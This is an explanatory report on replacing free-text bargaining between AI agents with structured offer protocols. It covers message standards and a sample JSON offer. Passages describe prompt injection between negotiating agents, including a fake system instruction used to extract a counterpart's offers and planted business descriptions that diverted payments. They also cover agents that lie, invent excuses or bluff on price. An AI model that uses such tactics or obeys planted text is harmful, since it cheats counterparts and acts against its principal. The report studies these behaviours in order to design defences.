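# Structured offer protocols in place of free-text bargaining between AI agents

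## From conversation to structured offers

A structured offer protocol is a set of public rules under which software agents bargain by exchanging machine-readable proposals instead of messages in ordinary language. A proposal might contain nothing but a price of 85. The rules fix what an agent may send, when it may send it and what ends the negotiation. Some protocols involve no bargaining, and instead one side posts a price or each side submits a number to a program that decides whether they trade. Automated negotiators used structured offers for decades before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made free-text bargaining between machines practical.

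Firms already delegate real bargaining to AI systems. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI negotiate replenishment terms without human approval for cheap, frequently bought goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office marketplace, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

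### One sale, told twice

A woman wants to sell a used camera and will take no less than $60. A man wants to buy one and will pay no more than $100. Each asks their own AI agent to negotiate the price and tells only that agent their limit.

In free text, the negotiation might go as follows. The seller's agent asks for $95 and adds that another buyer is coming to see the camera this evening. The buyer's agent answers that the same model sells for $70 elsewhere, offers $65, and asks whether the battery still holds its charge. The seller's agent replies that the battery is new and that the owner cannot go below $85. The buyer's agent writes that $78 is the most it is authorized to spend and that it will look elsewhere if the seller's agent refuses. The seller's agent accepts the $78.

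Under a protocol that permits only prices and acceptances, the same negotiation takes five messages: offer 95, offer 65, offer 85, offer 78, accept.

The structured offers leave out the rival buyer, the market comparison, the question about the battery and the threat to leave. Some of this is no loss. Both statements about limits were false, since the owner could go down to $60 and the buyer's agent had authority up to $100. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning messages sent without expense or commitment. But the answer about the battery was true, and a buyer who cannot ask may bid as if the battery were dead.

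Structured offers still carry information through their numbers, order and timing. The seller's agent came down by $10 and the buyer's agent went up by $13, and each can use the other's move to guess how much room the other has left. The offers also show patience. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations on eBay and found that more patient buyers obtained lower prices, as summarised in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026).

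### What the parties stand to gain

The camera's owner and the man who wants it are the principals, the people for whom the agents negotiate. Each agent's counterpart is the agent on the other side. The distinction matters because a principal sees little of the negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) write that a firm configures an agent instead of bargaining itself, and that the prompt (the agent's written instructions) takes the place of a contract between firm and agent.

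A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept rather than have no deal. Here the buyer's reservation price, *b*, is $100 and the seller's, *s*, is $60. At an agreed price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. At $78, the buyer gains $22 and the seller gains $18. The two gains add up to *b* − *s*, or $40, whatever the price. This total is the surplus, the value that the deal creates over no deal. The price only divides the surplus, here 55% to the buyer and 45% to the seller.

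Any price from $60 to $100 is individually rational, meaning that it leaves no party worse off than no deal would. At $105, the buyer would be $5 worse off. Weaker language models often make this mistake, even though an agent has access to its own limit. Liang and Xu had models negotiate supply contracts. The cheapest or oldest tier, which included GPT-4o-mini, accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, while the flagship tier accepted none.

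Efficiency is the share of the largest possible joint surplus that the parties realise. It does not measure fairness. A sale at $61 and a sale at $99 are both fully efficient, because the camera goes to the person who values it more. When the parties negotiate only the price of a single item, each negotiation scores either 100% or zero, ignoring any losses from delay. Scores in between are possible when they must settle other terms too. Liang and Xu's agents had to agree on a quantity as well as a payment, and a badly chosen quantity wastes part of the surplus even when the agents reach a deal.

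Each side knows its own reservation price and can only guess at the other's, so neither agent can be sure that a deal is possible. If the buyer's limit had been $50, no price would have suited both sides, and the agents should have walked away. A high rate of agreement is therefore not good in itself. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between five models and included 200 product listings, out of 600, that offered no possible gain. Most agents walked away from these, but GPT-4.1, when it was selling, agreed to a loss in 2.3% of them.

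### Protocol and strategy

*A Software Framework for Automated Negotiation* (Bartolini, Preist and Jennings, 2005) distinguishes a negotiation's rules, which all parties must share, from an agent's strategy, which is private and shows only through the agent's actions.

Under one possible protocol for the camera sale, the seller's agent makes the first offer, the agents take turns, each message is either a price or an acceptance, and the negotiation ends without a deal after ten rounds with no acceptance. One seller's agent might follow this protocol by opening at $95, coming down by at most $10 at a time and stopping at $60. Another could follow it by opening at $80 and never lowering its price. A program that monitors the messages can fully enforce the protocol, for instance by refusing an offer sent out of turn. It can also require each new offer to be better for the other side than the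 sender's last one. But it cannot determine whether an agent that holds out at $85 has reached its limit or is bluffing.

Bartolini and colleagues complain that protocols often leave out rules. A standard English auction protocol from FIPA, an agent-standards body, specified which messages could follow which, but not when the auction closes or that a bid must beat the highest so far. Programmers had to learn these rules elsewhere and build them into each agent. Bartolini and colleagues use "protocol" only for the flow of messages and call the full set of rules a "mechanism". In this report, "protocol" covers all the public rules, including those on valid offers and on the end of the negotiation.

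How much strategy matters depends on the protocol. *Automated Negotiation*, by Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, points out that in some auctions a bidder can do no better than bid up to its true reservation price, so a more capable agent gains nothing from cleverer strategy. In open bargaining, the agent that reasons better gets more. Project Deal gives a small example. In two of its four parallel markets, each participant's agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. Across items that sold in more than one market, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku. Participants rated deals by either model as equally fair.

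The participants were volunteers from one office, trading for small sums. Their result also does not imply that a stricter format would put all agents on an equal footing. When Liang and Xu limited their agents to exchanging numbers, models from different companies still divided the surplus in characteristic ways, so some of what makes a strong negotiator lies in the offers themselves.

### Degrees of restriction

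Between open conversation and a fixed price lie several intermediate arrangements, and a designer can choose among them.

Free text is the least restricted format. The agents in Project Deal found partners, proposed prices and closed deals in natural language, "without a prebaked negotiation protocol". They could haggle over a bicycle's worn tyres, or arrange for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog, a deal that no one would have thought to design a form for. Free text also let one agent in the dog negotiation blame its slow reply on a house move that it had made up. It can also be unclear what anyone has offered, because a price in a message may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Bergemann and colleagues call this the measurement problem. In the camera sale, for example, the buyer's agent mentions $70 as a market price, but a program that scans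 the chat for numbers could take it for a bid.

Their remedy is to keep the free text and add binding structured offers. Agents in their system have separate commands for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, and sending a message, and only the first two can produce a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, separates messages from offers in a similar way. The agent under test replies in JSON, a text format made of named fields, one of which holds a message. Its simulated counterpart first settles on a decision and a price, and a separate component then puts them into words but cannot change the price. This separation protects the record of the deal, but it protects the agent less, because the agent still reads everything the counterpart sends, including attacks.

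A structured record can still be wrong if a field is filled in carelessly. Liang and Xu let their agents chat alongside their formal offers. They used a language model to extract the final terms from each conversation and a second model to check a sample of 300 negotiations. The two models' results differed on one payment, where an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total. A wider search found four contracts with this error.

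The next degree leaves only structured offers, as in the five-message camera sale. How well this works depends on what a reply may contain. Jennings and colleagues argue that if the recipient can only accept or reject, the proposer doesn't learn why its offer failed or how close it came, and has to search almost blindly when the offer has several terms. A counter-offer of $65 in answer to $95 at least shows the proposer which way to move and how far apart the two sides are. What they call a critique also helps, by marking which part of a proposal is at fault, for example that the price is fine but the delivery date is too late. Their examples are in English, but a form can carry the same content in a field. The shipping company Maersk uses something close to this when it asks suppliers for quotes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a supplier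 enters a price and the software answers with green, amber or red, without revealing the price Maersk has in mind.

With a single posted price, the buyer's agent can only accept or refuse. If the seller's agent names $80 and the buyer's agent accepts, each side gains $20. If the seller's agent misjudges and names $105, the sale fails and the two sides lose the full $40 gain, because the buyer's agent can't offer $95 instead. Shops already sell to people this way, and Walmart is extending the practice to AI agents. Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026) reports that approved shopping agents can use Walmart's new Agent Gateway to search the catalogue and pay, and that they see the same prices as human customers.

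In a sealed-bid protocol, each agent sends one figure to a program that neither controls, and the program applies a published rule. Suppose the rule is that they trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept as little as $60, honest figures give a price of $80. Neither agent can press the other, because neither hears from the other before the result. But each has a reason to shade its figure. If the buyer's agent enters $84 and the seller's agent enters an honest $60, the price falls to $72. If the seller's agent also shades, entering $86, there is no trade, and the two sides together lose the $40 they would have gained. Without an outside subsidy, no rule can prevent all such losses while both limits stay private.

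Each restriction removes some means of manipulation, but also some means of discovering value. Both the invented rival buyer and prompt injection, the planting of text that makes an agent act against its principal, require free text. But suppose the camera's owner also has a spare lens, worth $5 to her and $25 to the buyer. Including the lens raises the surplus from $40 to $60. In conversation, a chance question might reveal the lens. If the protocol has only a price field, neither agent can propose including it, however good its strategy. Jennings and colleagues list other things that bare offers cannot convey, such as that the law forbids a sale or that new stock arrives next month. The only direct measurement among these works suggests a modest loss, with efficiency in Liang and Xu's negotiations falling from 95.4% with messages to 92.8% without. However, their contracts consisted only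 of a quantity and a payment, and the prompts had already told both agents the retail price, the production cost and the payoff formulas. The loss would probably be larger if the agents had something like the spare lens to discover.

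## Deciding whether to remove free text

How much removing free text protects against manipulation depends on how much of the danger comes from language. A seller's agent that opens at $300 for the camera, or replies before any rival, benefits from the number or the timing, and would benefit just as much under a protocol without text. The attacks that need language differ a lot in how much harm researchers have measured and in how fully a numbers-only channel stops them.

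### Planted instructions

A language model receives its principal's instructions and the counterpart's messages as a single sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the principal's text priority over the counterpart's, but training does not guarantee that they will. A counterpart can therefore write a message that looks like an instruction from the system's operator, and some models will follow it.

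*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job in a round robin of over 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. One entry, Inject+Voss, sent its counterpart a message disguised as a system instruction. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the message asked for the counterpart's offers, from first to last, and promised that the other side would not see the reply. When the counterpart later proposed anything less favourable than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to agree to that. Inject+Voss ranked among the best agents at claiming value.

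The agents that negotiated with Inject+Voss rated it in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. This lowered its overall rank because the organisers included satisfaction in the score. An agent in an open market that will never meet the same counterpart again would not face that penalty.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested planted instructions on a wider range of models. In their simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, a customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, exchanges free-text messages with their agents, receives structured order proposals and pays for one. The researchers added manipulative text to a business's description. One version ordered customers' agents always to choose that business. A stronger version imitated an emergency alert and accused competitors of crime and contamination.

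GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the emergency version still won the restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments from Gemini. These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may well do better. But the researchers wrote their attack texts in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep rewording the ones that failed. A protocol's designer also can't choose which model each party brings.

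A channel that carries only numbers and choices from a fixed list removes this attack completely, provided that the agent reads nothing else the counterpart has written. In Magentic Marketplace, the planted text was in the business descriptions returned with the search results, not in the negotiation messages. Replacing the chat with a price field would therefore leave the agent exposed if sellers could still write their own product descriptions.

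### False claims and borrowed authority

An agent chooses its next offer based on everything it has read. If the seller's agent writes that the camera cost its owner $85 last month, the buyer's agent has no receipt to check and can only decide how much to believe the claim. Any belief raises its estimate of the seller's reservation price. Invented authority works in much the same way but relies on someone else's standing, such as that of a prize jury, a certifier, or a boss who has supposedly forbidden any further discount.

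Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses falsely claim awards and large numbers of satisfied customers. The stronger models mostly ignored these claims, but GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to the businesses that made them.

Those lies were in advertisements, whereas *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examined lies told during bargaining. Buyer and seller agents negotiated over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously submitted a price and a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask. Sometimes both agents knew both reservation prices, sometimes only one agent did, and sometimes each knew only its own. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played 320 negotiations against a copy of itself. A judge model that could see the true reservation prices then scored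 honesty and credulity from 0 to 4.

When one side knew more than the other, its agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, on a scale where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. The less informed agents averaged 2.25 to 2.69 for credulity, slightly more trusting than the midpoint, which stands for critical evaluation. The better-informed agents still did not profit. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a buyer who did not know the seller's limit took 70% of the surplus from a seller who knew both limits. All five models showed the same pattern, whether the buyer or the seller knew more.

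The prices show that the informed agent tended to concede towards an ambitious number from an agent that knew less, although one passage in the paper describes the uninformed side as giving way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the lies were not credible enough to move the price, whereas a bare number contains no claim to doubt. In the more ordinary situation, where each side knows only its own limit, agents from four of the five models were more sceptical than the midpoint.

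Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, found that lying more than the opponent was associated with a larger share of the surplus. They set 13 models against one another in three cases adapted from business-school courses: the price of a service, a job offer and a licence. The agents exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds. Judge models, which were not told who wrote the messages, estimated the lie rate at about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even the largest possible gap in lie rate, between an agent that always lies and one that never does, would be associated with only 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus, or about $1.30 of the $40 at stake in the camera sale.

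A worse reputation, also as scored by judge models, went with a larger share. The raw figure of 22.79 points per unit is far larger than the one for lying, but the models' average reputation scores all lay within about a tenth of the scale. For a difference of one standard deviation, the two associations are nearly equal, at 1.9 points for lying and 1.8 for a worse reputation. Neither figure shows that lying caused the gain, since an aggressive bargainer may both lie more and concede less. Grok 4 got competitive results with few lies.

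So false claims cause modest measured harm compared with planted instructions, at least between capable models. Removing text eliminates the invented cost and the invented award, but agents can still bluff with their prices. Training can even move the harm entirely from the messages to the offers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. Its honesty fell, and in one set-up the trained seller's average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer. In another, where the model trained against itself, its messages remained bland pleasantries while its offers moved past the counterpart's limit. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators in both prose and numeric bargaining, reports that the models anchored their offers at the extremes of the range where a deal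 was possible.

### Pressure and probing questions

Language models learn from human writing, in which people who feel frightened, hurried or guilty often give way. An attacker might appeal to these feelings in the hope that the model has learned to give way too. Bansal and colleagues tested one such appeal, a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants, and again it had little effect on the stronger models.

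Bullying did worse than that in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. So many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim any value. However, the organisers had reminded every agent that it could leave, and an agent told by its principal to close a deal on any terms might be less able to resist bullying. Without free text, an agent can't frighten or shame a counterpart, but it can still apply pressure by refusing to concede as a deadline approaches.

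Gentler approaches are harder to defend against. Another competitor, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied. Questions work on a language model because its prompt usually contains its reservation price and developers train it to answer helpfully. An agent that would refuse to state its limit may still mention its budget, its deadline or the size of discount that would need its principal's approval, and each answer narrows the range of possible limits. An agent can also reveal its private planning by including it in a message. The prompt that earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations included safeguards against this.

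Numbers-only bargaining also prevents this. The counterpart has to guess the limit from the concessions, which is slower and less exact. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test individual tactics systematically, so it remains unclear how much a counterpart can learn from an ordinary question.

### What honest parties lose

The same friendliness and questions also help honest agents reach deals. Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate every competitor's prompt for warmth from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with the results. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often, both in the chair sale and in negotiations with several terms. When there were several terms, they also earned more points and created more value with their counterparts. Asking questions and expressing gratitude were also associated with more deals.

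Warm agents had an advantage because their negotiations broke down less often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. A warm agent with a stock of cameras would therefore sell more of them, but at a somewhat lower price each. Whether that is good for the principal depends on how much a lost sale costs.

Agents without text may not reach fewer deals. Warmth helps partly because a counterpart may leave if it finds the messages hostile, and removing text removes hostile messages as well as warm ones. All the negotiations in this competition used text, so only experiments without it can settle the question. The small efficiency loss that Liang and Xu measured suggests that the effect of removing text may be small.

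The loss of information is more certain. In Magentic Marketplace, a customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a meal that lacks either is worth nothing to them. The customer's agent has to ask businesses about prices and amenities. With ordinary keyword search, agents running on the larger commercial models still produced more total benefit for customers than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, without any information about amenities. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome.

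This gain probably doesn't require prose. The amenities in the underlying data are yes-or-no entries, such as whether a restaurant has parking, and a form could have conveyed them just as well. Prose is worth keeping for requests that the form's author did not foresee, such as the one for the camera's spare lens.

Longer conversations can also harm customers. Bansal and colleagues found that when agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers did worse by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that talking to unsuitable businesses fills the agent's context with irrelevant text and brings in poor proposals early. Early proposals matter because agents from every model tested chose the first one to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. The proposals were already structured, so removing the chat would not fix this bias towards the first proposal.

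### When removal is worth considering

The case for removing free text is strongest for standard goods that are traded repeatedly. A firm that buys printer paper every month already knows that its agent needs to ask about weight, brightness, quantity and delivery date, and each of these can become a field in a form. That leaves almost nothing to settle but price, and in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, agents lied more when only price was open. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% when several terms were open and 46.8% when only price was. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the claims that price bargaining invites, such as those about costs, urgency or competing quotes, which the other side cannot check. In such trades, free text adds little information that a form could not carry, and much of what it does add is unreliable.

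The case for removing free text is stronger when counterparts are unknown. On an open marketplace anyone can connect an agent, and the other parties cannot tell which model it runs on or what its prompt contains. An attacker can try a planted instruction on thousands of agents at almost no cost and needs only a few of them to comply. The case is also stronger if a principal wants to run its own agent on a small, cheap model, since the small models in these experiments were the least resistant. A principal who can afford a more resistant model faces less risk from free text, but still some.

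Repeated trades of the same kind favour removing free text, because the effort of writing the form is spread over many deals. Repeated trades with the same partner are a reason to keep it, since a partner who expects to come back has a reason to stay honest, and a good relationship may be worth more than the last few dollars of any one deal. The experiments give little guidance here because neither Vaccaro and colleagues nor Miceli-Barone and colleagues let agents carry memories from one negotiation to the next.

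Removing free text is a poor choice when the parties do not yet know everything they need to negotiate. A company that commissions custom software, or buys a used machine of uncertain condition, learns what matters partly through conversation. A form written in advance may leave out the most important term, and the record will not show that the agents missed it.

Removing free text can also be premature because some models struggle to format structured messages correctly. In PieArena, only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's final outputs and 61.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's met the required format, often because the agent had added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. A strict protocol would reject those messages and might lose deals that both sides wanted. Better software around the agent can fix much of this, so the problem is more a reason to test before removing free text than a reason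 to keep it.

Removing free text also has less benefit when the parties have other remedies. Two firms with a long-standing contract can sue over a false statement or take their business elsewhere. Their agents still need protection from planted instructions, which could enter through a compromised system on either side, but banning free text to provide it has a serious drawback if the firms rely on that conversation to solve problems together.

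## Choosing a message format

Once agents stop bargaining in free text, a program must be able to act on each message without interpreting prose. Besides a number such as 78, each message must therefore specify who sent it, whether it is an offer or an acceptance, which item it concerns, which earlier message it answers and how long it remains valid. Computer scientists worked out most of these fields decades ago while looking for ways to divide work between computers.

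### Announcement, bids, award and report

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to hand tasks to one another by contract. The computer that has a task is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. In Smith's example, the network maps vehicle traffic, and computers with processing power look for sensors that can supply data. Hiring a courier could follow the same steps.

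A camera shop's agent needs a parcel delivered across town today, so it broadcasts an announcement with four slots. The first briefly describes the task and gives the shop's location. The second lists what a bidder must have, here a van. The third specifies what a bid must contain, here a price and a delivery time, so that the shop's agent can compare bids directly. The fourth sets noon as the deadline for bids.

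Three couriers bid: $12 for delivery by 3 p.m., $9 by 6 p.m. and $15 by 1 p.m. A fourth has only bicycles, so its agent ignores the announcement. The shop's agent decides that 3 p.m. is soon enough and sends the first courier an award, which contains the recipient's address and whatever else the courier needs to start. After the delivery, the courier's agent sends a report with the result. The losing bidders hear nothing, because Smith wanted to limit the number of messages.

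The shop's agent could also have awarded the job before noon, as soon as it received a satisfactory bid. If no bids arrived, it could ask every courier for an immediate answer from a fixed list: busy, ineligible, or more interested in other tasks. The shop could ask busy couriers again later, but if many couriers were ineligible, it may need to drop its requirement for a van. A short list of reason codes gives the shop more information than a bare refusal, without allowing free text.

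Bids in Contract Net are binding, and a bidder may have several outstanding at once. If it wins more than one task, it queues them. Smith accepted the resulting delays because letting bidders refuse awards would have required more messages. His computers were cooperating on a single problem, but couriers that work for themselves could bid for more parcels than they can carry and deliver only the best-paid ones. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed that the parties agree in advance what a contractor must pay if it backs out.

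Smith's system let any message include private information, set off by a special character, in a code that only some of the computers understood. This saved space in a cooperative network, but it would be unsafe in a negotiation between strangers because messages could again carry planted instructions.

Contract Net also has no counter-offer. If the shop's agent likes delivery by 3 p.m. but wants to pay $10, it can only announce the task again.

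### Message types and fields

Contract Net covers one kind of exchange. In the early 1990s, researchers in a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, developed a more general language for communication between programs, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). It draws on speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, which studies how people do things by speaking. For example, someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so. KQML therefore separates the act from its content. Each message has a type, called a performative, that identifies the act, such as asking or telling, and a content field that can hold an expression in another language.

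The message specification from the standards body FIPA (2002) defines 13 fields, including the performative, the sender and receiver, the content, the protocol in use, an identifier for the conversation, a reference to the message being answered, and the time by which the sender wants a reply. Only the performative is mandatory, so a sender can remain anonymous by leaving out its name.

FIPA (2002), a library of 22 message types, includes an example in which one agent asks another for a proposal to sell 50 boxes of plums. The performative is a call for proposals, and the content consists of the action (sell 50 plums) and a condition (a price below 10). Another field identifies the shared vocabulary, "fruit-market", that defines "plum" and "price". The message does not specify a currency, or whether the 10 is for one box or all 50. Unless the vocabulary settles this, both agents can follow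 the standard and still disagree about the price by a factor of 50.

FIPA (2002) added explicit replies to its own version of Contract Net. The shop's agent sends a call for proposals with a deadline, and each courier's agent answers with a proposal or a refusal. The shop's agent then accepts or rejects each proposal, so the losing bidders are told the outcome. A proposal binds the courier once the shop's agent accepts it. The courier later reports that it has finished the job or failed.

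At any point, either side may reply that it has not understood a message. FIPA warns that such a reply may end the whole exchange and cancel commitments already made. This rule makes sense when a message really was unclear, but a courier could also use it to back out of a price it had agreed to. A negotiation protocol should therefore reject malformed messages on arrival and prevent later messages from undoing a concluded deal.

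FIPA's message types allow haggling, because an agent may answer one proposal with another. But in the two-party Propose protocol (FIPA, 2000), the recipient can only accept, reject or report that it has not understood. The iterated version of Contract Net comes closer to bargaining, since the manager can respond to the first bids with a revised call and collect new ones. In that revised call, the shop's agent could ask for delivery by 3 p.m. at no more than $10. The call only invites bids, so the courier's agent cannot close the deal by accepting it.

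### What a message commits its sender to

FIPA also defined each type of message in terms of what the sender believes and intends. Under FIPA's definition, a seller's agent may inform a buyer's agent of a claim only if it believes the claim and does not think that the buyer's agent already has a view on it. The purpose of the message is to make the buyer's agent believe the claim. An acceptance is a special case, in which the sender informs the receiver that it intends the receiver to carry out the proposed action.

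Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected that nobody can check such meanings from outside. Suppose the camera seller's agent informs the buyer's agent that a rival buyer is coming this evening. A program that monitors the messages can confirm that this one has the right fields. To determine whether the seller's agent obeyed the standard, the program would also need access to that agent's beliefs, and trading firms are unlikely to open their agents to inspection. FIPA required any agent that uses the message types to follow their definitions, but no outsider could enforce this rule. A footnote excludes from the standard agents that might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information.

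The definitions fit bargaining badly even when nobody lies. An agent that opens at $95 but would take $60 does not firmly intend to sell only at $95. FIPA acknowledges that an agent may bid one price while being prepared to accept another, but leaves the matter to a future extension.

Singh and others responded by defining a message by the public commitments it creates. On this view, the buyer's offer of $78 means that if the seller accepts in time and hands over the camera, the buyer owes $78. The offer implies nothing about the most the buyer would pay, so an agent can bargain hard without misusing the message. Anyone with a copy of the messages can work out which commitments exist, but may need further evidence, such as a delivery receipt, to tell whether the parties kept them.

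A protocol can treat some factual statements in the same way. If a form has a field for the battery's age, the rules can make the seller responsible for what its agent enters there, and a buyer who receives a worn-out battery can use the record to support a complaint. But no one could check the claim about a rival buyer afterwards, which is a good reason to leave it out of the form. Commitments also need someone to enforce them, because a record of a broken promise is of little use if nobody can find the seller.

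Neither KQML nor FIPA's language became the usual way for companies to trade online. The specifications suggest some practical reasons, but not which mattered most. FIPA's 13 fields do not include a signature, and trading partners had to write for themselves the vocabularies that express most of a deal's meaning. FIPA also states that its protocols do not cover the effects of cancelled actions or unexpected endings. A company selling to strangers would have had to solve these problems before its first sale. FIPA's language was hard even for specialists to use, and FIPA warned that using it without a ready-made protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

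### What current specifications carry

The best-known current standard for communication between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, and other agents send it tasks. Each task moves through fixed states such as submitted, working, input required and completed. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, report that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A. They add that it covers how agents find and reach each other but guarantees nothing about the quality of a negotiation. An A2A message can carry any structured data, including an offer, but the two sides must agree separately on what an offer looks like. A2A's "rejected" state applies to a task, so it cannot be used to reject a price.

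Two standards from September 2025 deal with buying and paying. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the merchant prepares and signs a cart with a fixed price, and the buyer signs to approve it. The agents may haggle before the merchant signs, but the protocol has no message for that. In the first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, a buyer's agent sends a list of items and quantities, and the merchant's server returns the prices, taxes and delivery options. The agent can then change the order, pay or cancel, but the protocol has no field for proposing a lower price. Both standards therefore suit posted prices, and the camera buyer's agent could not use either to counter $85 with $78.

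To add bargaining to A2A, Albayaydh and Zhao wrote a format for alternating offers that are sent inside A2A messages. Each offer contains the task's identifier, a turn number, the proposed terms and the turn on which the negotiation must end. An acceptance must refer to a particular offer, and an agent that walks away must give a reason code. A program between the agents checks every message against a list of invariants (conditions that must hold at every step) and sends back any message that violates one.

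One of these invariants shows how easily such a list can go wrong. The agents divide goods, and each offer states the share of each good that its sender wants for itself. The invariant requires the two agents' latest shares of any good to add up to no more than 100%. Read literally, this means that once one agent asks for 80%, the other can ask for at most 20%, and so must concede the first agent's full demand. The rule is a sensible test of whether two demands are compatible, but if every offer had to satisfy it, the agents could never make conflicting demands.

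*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) revives Contract Net more directly. In its system, personal agents exchange five types of JSON message: call for proposals, offer, accept, reject and acknowledgement. Each message has an envelope with an identifier, a time, the sender, the recipients and a period of validity. The envelope contains a payload that must match a published format. A gateway confirms the sender's identity and checks the format before delivering the message.

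LLM-X also has a format for alternating offers, with fields for the proposed terms, how long they are valid and the conditions for accepting them. This gives it a true counter-offer step. Lorenzoni and colleagues call the pattern a FIPA standard, though none of the FIPA protocols described above has it. They did not test it, as their experiments used only the Contract Net format, with simple scripted programs in place of language models.

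The longest experiment ran for 12 hours with 12 bidders and produced 9,672 offers, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the system can carry the messages, but we can learn little about negotiation from it, because in the two-minute runs every round ended without an acceptance under two of the three rules for choosing an offer. A language model would also take far longer than 6 milliseconds to compose a reply.

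Lorenzoni and colleagues expect format checks to reduce prompt injection, among other threats, but that depends on what the format permits. An offer in LLM-X includes a field for conditions, and if that field accepts any text, a planted instruction passes the check just as a delivery date would. A JSON message is a structured offer only if the format also limits the values its fields can take.

### One complete offer

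The following message is the fourth of five in the camera sale. In it, the buyer's agent counters an offer of $85 with $78. The field names are illustrative.

```json
{
  "protocol": "single-item-sale-v1",
  "negotiation": "n-5521",
  "message": "m-4",
  "type": "offer",
  "from": "buyer-agent-17",
  "to": "seller-agent-08",
  "turn": 4,
  "answers": "m-3",
  "terms": {
    "item": "listing-301",
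    "total_price_cents": 7800,
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "expires": "2026-10-09T18:00:00Z",
  "signature": "<signature over all fields above>"
}
```

The protocol field identifies the exact version of the rules, so that neither side can later appeal to different ones. The negotiation number distinguishes this sale from any others the same two agents are conducting. The message number lets the recipient recognize duplicate offers and acceptances, which can occur because systems such as LLM-X resend a message when no acknowledgement arrives. Without this number, a repeated acceptance could be counted as a second purchase.

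The "from" field identifies the agent that made the offer, so the receiving program can look up that agent's principal. The "to" field matters because a signed offer is easy to copy. Without this field, the seller's agent could pass the message to someone else with an identical camera, who might then claim that the buyer made the offer to them.

The turn number lets a program reject messages sent out of order and detect missing ones. It also shows how close the negotiation is to its ten-round limit.

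The "answers" field refers to the $85 offer. In an acceptance, the same field identifies the offer accepted, which prevents a common confusion in free text. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 unstructured negotiations on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a program search the messages for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. The program recorded three failures, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two were agreements in slightly different wording. In the third, an agent had written ACCEPT underneath its own counter-offer. If every acceptance must refer to a message from the other side, a program can reject that mistake immediately.

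Every offer restates all the terms, even those that have not changed, so nobody has to piece together a deal from several messages. Each offer identifies the item by a listing number that the program can look up, because a written description would reintroduce free text. The price field has "total" in its name to prevent the per-unit errors that Liang and Xu found, and it gives the price in whole cents to avoid rounding disputes.

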